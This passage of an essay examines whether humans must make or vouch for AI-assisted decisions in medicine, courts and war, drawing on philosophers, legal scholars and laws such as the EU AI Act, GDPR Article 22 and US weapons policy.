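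In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka worries that people who supervise AI will often be blamed for errors they could do little to prevent. She quotes a study for the Council of Europe in which the lawyer Karen Yeung warns that supervisors may be reluctant to intervene, and may end up mainly "soaking up fault" for systems they only partly control. For example, a doctor given 12 seconds to approve each of a machine's verdicts can protect few patients from its errors, but the hospital can still blame her for them.

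Legislators can move responsibility to whoever had control. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must answer for how its authorised self-driving car drives. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat if, for example, the car runs a red light while driving itself. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. The court must presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

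Such laws disprove the claim that automation must leave nobody responsible. A hospital can also assign responsibility itself. The board could answer for the threshold, the supplier for whether the software performs as well as it did in tests, and the health worker for what she saw and typed. The girl's parents may still want more than compensation. They may want somebody to explain what happened and admit any mistake, and a manufacturer can pay for a defect without doing either.

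### Can a machine's output be a reason to act?

Sparrow et al. argue that the responsibility gap also affects what people can believe. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats making a claim as an action that commits the speaker. Someone who tells you the house is on fire must be ready to give reasons if you doubt her, and ought to be leaving. A two-year-old who confidently says the same thing but makes no move to leave hasn't understood what he is saying.

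On this view, only someone whom others can hold responsible can make a claim. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, so its output isn't a claim and can't serve as testimony, which is one person's word offered to another as a reason to believe something. Sparrow et al. conclude that the output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for it.

AI has been compared to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as he could from a light sensor. But the parrot can't defend its squawk, and if the listener is misled, he can blame only his own trust in it.

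The parrot example also makes the conclusion less dramatic. A smoke alarm can't defend itself either, but it still gives people a very good reason to leave a building. Sparrow et al. can accept this, because somebody has tested the alarm and vouches for it. They allow that a person may vouch for a machine without fully explaining how it works, if she has observed over time that it is reliable and her peers trust her judgement. A senior doctor or a regulator could therefore vouch for a sepsis alarm in general because of its record, so the argument doesn't require a human decision about each patient.

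It does require somebody who is in a position to vouch. A doctor who defends a fatal decision by saying she followed the machine is offering an excuse. To justify the decision, she would need reasons for relying on the machine, such as its results on similar patients. If her hospital made her use it and never showed her any results, it would be unfair to treat its outputs as her claims. That would make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for the machine's false outputs as well as for the actions based on them.

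Reliability may not be enough either. In Sparrow et al.'s example, a police force that relies on crime predictions must also defend the arrests that follow, especially if they fall on a minority that the police have long treated unfairly. They point out that AI would be no less troubling in war if it only compiled lists of targets for soldiers to attack routinely. The soldiers would control the attacks, but nobody would vouch for the choice of targets.

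### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka thinks doctors and judges must do more than vouch for their decisions. They have duties to particular people, which in her view include bearing the moral weight of decisions about them. A judge who sends a man to prison for life should understand what the sentence means for him, feel its seriousness and endorse it as her own. An official who only passes on a machine's output does none of this, even if the output is correct. Such an official fails to show the man *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons.

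Her argument concerns decisions that leave time for thought, so it applies to the clinic but not to a collision-avoidance system. She also thinks people lose something when they hand over hard decisions. A judge who has to pronounce a harsh sentence may begin to question the law behind it, and a society that automates sentencing may stop asking such questions.

Part of her case relies on a mistaken contrast between human judgment and machines' use of statistics. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but the girl's parents would care very much whether her risk was 2% or 20%, and what a doctor knows about fevers also comes from other patients. Her objection is fairer if she means that the machine lacks facts about this girl, but then she is objecting to its accuracy.

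People don't always bear the weight of their decisions either. A clinician at the end of a long shift may send the girl home almost without thinking. A right to a human decision also has little value if the human lets a machine decide. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

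Susienka's argument is most convincing as a case for requiring somebody to understand the decision, endorse it for this patient and face the patient. A doctor with good reason to accept a machine's recommendation can do all three.

### A patient who would live under the machine's choice

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, has a tumour. Her doctor would treat it with drugs, but a machine recommends an operation. She would live if she had the operation and die if she had the drugs.

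If everyone somehow knew this, nobody would defend the drugs. It would be perverse to let Ruth die so that there was somebody to blame. The testimony argument lets the doctor rely on the machine if someone can vouch for it. The dignity argument gives Ruth a claim to a doctor who understands what the operation would mean for her, but the doctor can satisfy it by explaining the recommendation, listening to her and taking responsibility for what they do. It would be strange to let her die out of respect for her. If the right to a human decision belongs to Ruth, she can also give it up. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option and doesn't want to prevent people from choosing an AI judge.

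In practice nobody knows in advance who would live. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients like Ruth die because a doctor chose wrongly. The machine would save 15 of them but cause the deaths of 5 other patients whom doctors would have saved, so 10 would die in total. The families of those 5 other patients could truthfully complain that a doctor would have saved their relative.

The hospital could answer that nobody could tell beforehand who the 5 would be, and that the machine had cut every patient's risk from 2% to 1%. This seems a good answer unless the 5 all came from distant villages, because then the hospital would have raised their risk in order to lower other people's. An average can hide this, so a hospital should check who bears the machine's new errors before claiming that the machine is better for everyone.

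A doctor who thinks the machine is wrong about Ruth can't sincerely endorse the operation on her own medical grounds, but she can endorse following the machine, because in this example it is right 15 times out of 20 when the two disagree and a life depends on it. She can honestly tell Ruth that she would have chosen the drugs herself but that the machine has been right three times out of four in cases like this, and Ruth can then choose.

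Ruth may also have her own priorities. If the operation would leave her unable to speak, she might prefer the drugs and a shorter life. The machine's choice would then be better only by a standard that she rejects. This problem is worse for prison sentences, because no later event shows that a sentence was right. The case for a human judge is therefore stronger than the case for a human diagnosis.

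### A human decision or a better one?

Lawyers have a similar dispute about whether people have a right to a human decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), the law professor Courtney Cox reads Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese as replying that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

The reply starts from the fact that people are involved in every machine's decisions, because they chose its data and goals. Those who demand a human decision want a person to judge the case after the machine has encountered it. But their reasons don't seem to require this. Developers should fix a biased machine, and people are often biased too. A machine may fail to respect somebody's dignity, but so may a hurried official who treats them as a number.

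Cox illustrates the trade-off with animals. A person who meets a kangaroo on the road may cope better than a driverless car whose developers never thought of kangaroos. But squirrels are much more common, and human drivers who swerve to avoid them end up in ditches. The car might be safer overall even though it handles kangaroos very badly.

A machine's average accuracy is little comfort to the people it misjudges. Cox mentions Catherine Taylor, who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her file. The error came to light only when a conscientious official checked her file. An algorithm that ignored one of Tammy Dobbs's health conditions cut her medical assistance, and only a lawsuit uncovered the mistake. Huq argues that in such cases repairing the machine does more good in the long run than reviewing individual decisions. But somebody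 has to find an error before anyone can repair it, and Taylor couldn't wait for the next version. These cases support a right to have a person review a machine's decision, which is weaker than a right to have a person make the decision in the first place.

### Judge Mann's coin

The need for explanations is a weaker reason to insist on human decisions than it once seemed. Cox calls an explanation *aligned* if the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. Defendants want aligned explanations because a judge could write a respectable opinion to hide a prejudice. Complex models often can't provide them, but Cox argues that even a conscientious human judge sometimes can't either.

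In her imaginary case, a security researcher called Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist called Primo, who sues her. Judge Mann thinks two views of the law each have a 50% chance of being correct. One is that Turner must pay, because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means to save others. The other is that public necessity is a complete defence. Each view implies that the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake. Since he is equally likely to be right either way, it is rational for him to flip a coin.

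Turner wins the coin toss. If the judge mentioned the toss in his opinion, his ruling would be wrong on both views, because neither treats the case as a toss-up. He therefore writes only that public necessity is a complete defence. This explanation is legally sound on one of the views, but it omits the coin toss that decided the case. Cox thinks the same would happen with a more dignified tie-breaker, such as which side could better afford the loss.

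She concludes only that the demand for aligned explanations doesn't favour human judges over machines, not that explanations are worthless. Her argument is persuasive for some hard court cases, but it doesn't apply well to medicine. A doctor can tell Ruth that the choice was very close without making it wrong, and she may need to know this before she consents. Doctors can therefore often give the honest explanation that Judge Mann can't.

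### Better by which standard?

Cox also criticises the better-decision argument for assuming that people know what "better" means. They may have what she calls *normative uncertainty*, which is doubt about what they ought to do that would remain even if they knew all the facts. It differs from disagreement because one person can have it alone. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what people want, because here they don't know what they want.

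Developers usually respond by picking the most plausible standard and building it into the machine. Cox gives two objections. First, suppose the most plausible standard permits a ruling for either side, while a rival standard permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is then acceptable under both, but a machine that follows only the most plausible standard may rule for the defendant. Second, picking one standard ignores how much is at stake if it is wrong, so a machine could risk an unlikely but enormous mistake to avoid a probable but minor one.

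The clinic's threshold has the same problem. Suppose the hospital board is 90% confident that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% confident that it is 499 times as bad. If the board simply picks 19, the threshold is 5%, and the girl with a 2% risk goes home. If it averages the two figures, it gets

0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 499 = 67.

The threshold is then 1/68, or about 1.5%, and the machine raises an alarm.

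Unfortunately, the answer depends on how the board does the averaging. That sum assumes that a false alarm is equally bad on both views. The board could instead assume that a miss is equally bad on both, so that a false alarm is 1/19 as bad as a miss on one view and 1/499 as bad on the other. The average is then

0.9 × 1/19 + 0.1 × 1/499 ≈ 1/21,

which gives a threshold of about 4.5%, and the girl goes home. Neither view contains anything that tells the board which method is right. Cox acknowledges this difficulty of comparing moral theories on one scale, and says that solving it is far from trivial.

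Her objection is strong against a machine with a single built-in standard. It is a weaker argument for human decisions, because a doctor who has never thought about the ratio has in effect just picked one too. A machine could also apply several standards and refer the girl to a person whenever the results differed.

Cox thinks the useful question is how many cases a single choice should settle. A car has no time for debate, so people have to choose a rule in advance. In court, the purpose may be to work through a hard case, and a defendant may raise a fact that changes the judge's mind about which standard is correct. The clinic could do some of each, with the board setting one ratio for all children and a clinician free to depart from it when a parent raises something the board hadn't considered.

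### What the law requires

Most of the rules that people cite as guarantees of human control require only the possibility of a human decision.

| Rule | Must a person make the decision? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no, but a person must be able to override or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Often yes for decisions with serious effects, but with wide exceptions |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | No, but people must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement |
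| US and Chinese statements on nuclear weapons | Yes for the decision to use them, but the statements aren't binding |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include some used in courts, policing and electricity supply. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. If a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Courts use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it isn't binding.

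McClune complains that nobody has specified who the overseer is. Article 26 leaves this to the organisation that uses the system, which must appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Her argument that today's systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them is harder to answer. A legal power to object won't help patients much if using it damages a doctor's career.

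These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for health data.

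The right to a human decision depends largely on what counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided whom to lend to. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning might apply to a clinic whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, even if a health worker signs every form.

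*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes the same difficulty in an English programme to prevent falls. Software read social-care notes and predicted which older people would have a risk of falling recorded in the next nine months. A team then phoned everyone above a threshold and offered help such as exercise classes. Project staff reminded one another that a person always chose the care, but the software determined who got a call. One proposal was for a practitioner to review the people it flagged. That would remove some false alarms but would not help people below the threshold, whose cases nobody would have seen. European data protection authorities have said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but this does not help people whose cases never reach a reviewer.

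The programme ran under Britain's version of Article 22, which Parliament has since relaxed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform people and allow them to contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps the stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more permissive wording for the EU's article.

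The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person needn't approve each attack. A commander may exercise judgement in advance, when deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that will then select its own targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive is departmental policy, so the department can change it without Congress's approval.

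Governments have gone further with nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that people should keep control of the launch decision, but the statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

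The American promise is broader than the joint statement because the word "informing" extends it to the assessments that reach a president as well as the launch. The promise doesn't specify how much the human in the loop must be able to check. An officer who forwards a machine's warning within seconds would arguably satisfy it, and the president could then make an entirely human decision based on a false alarm.
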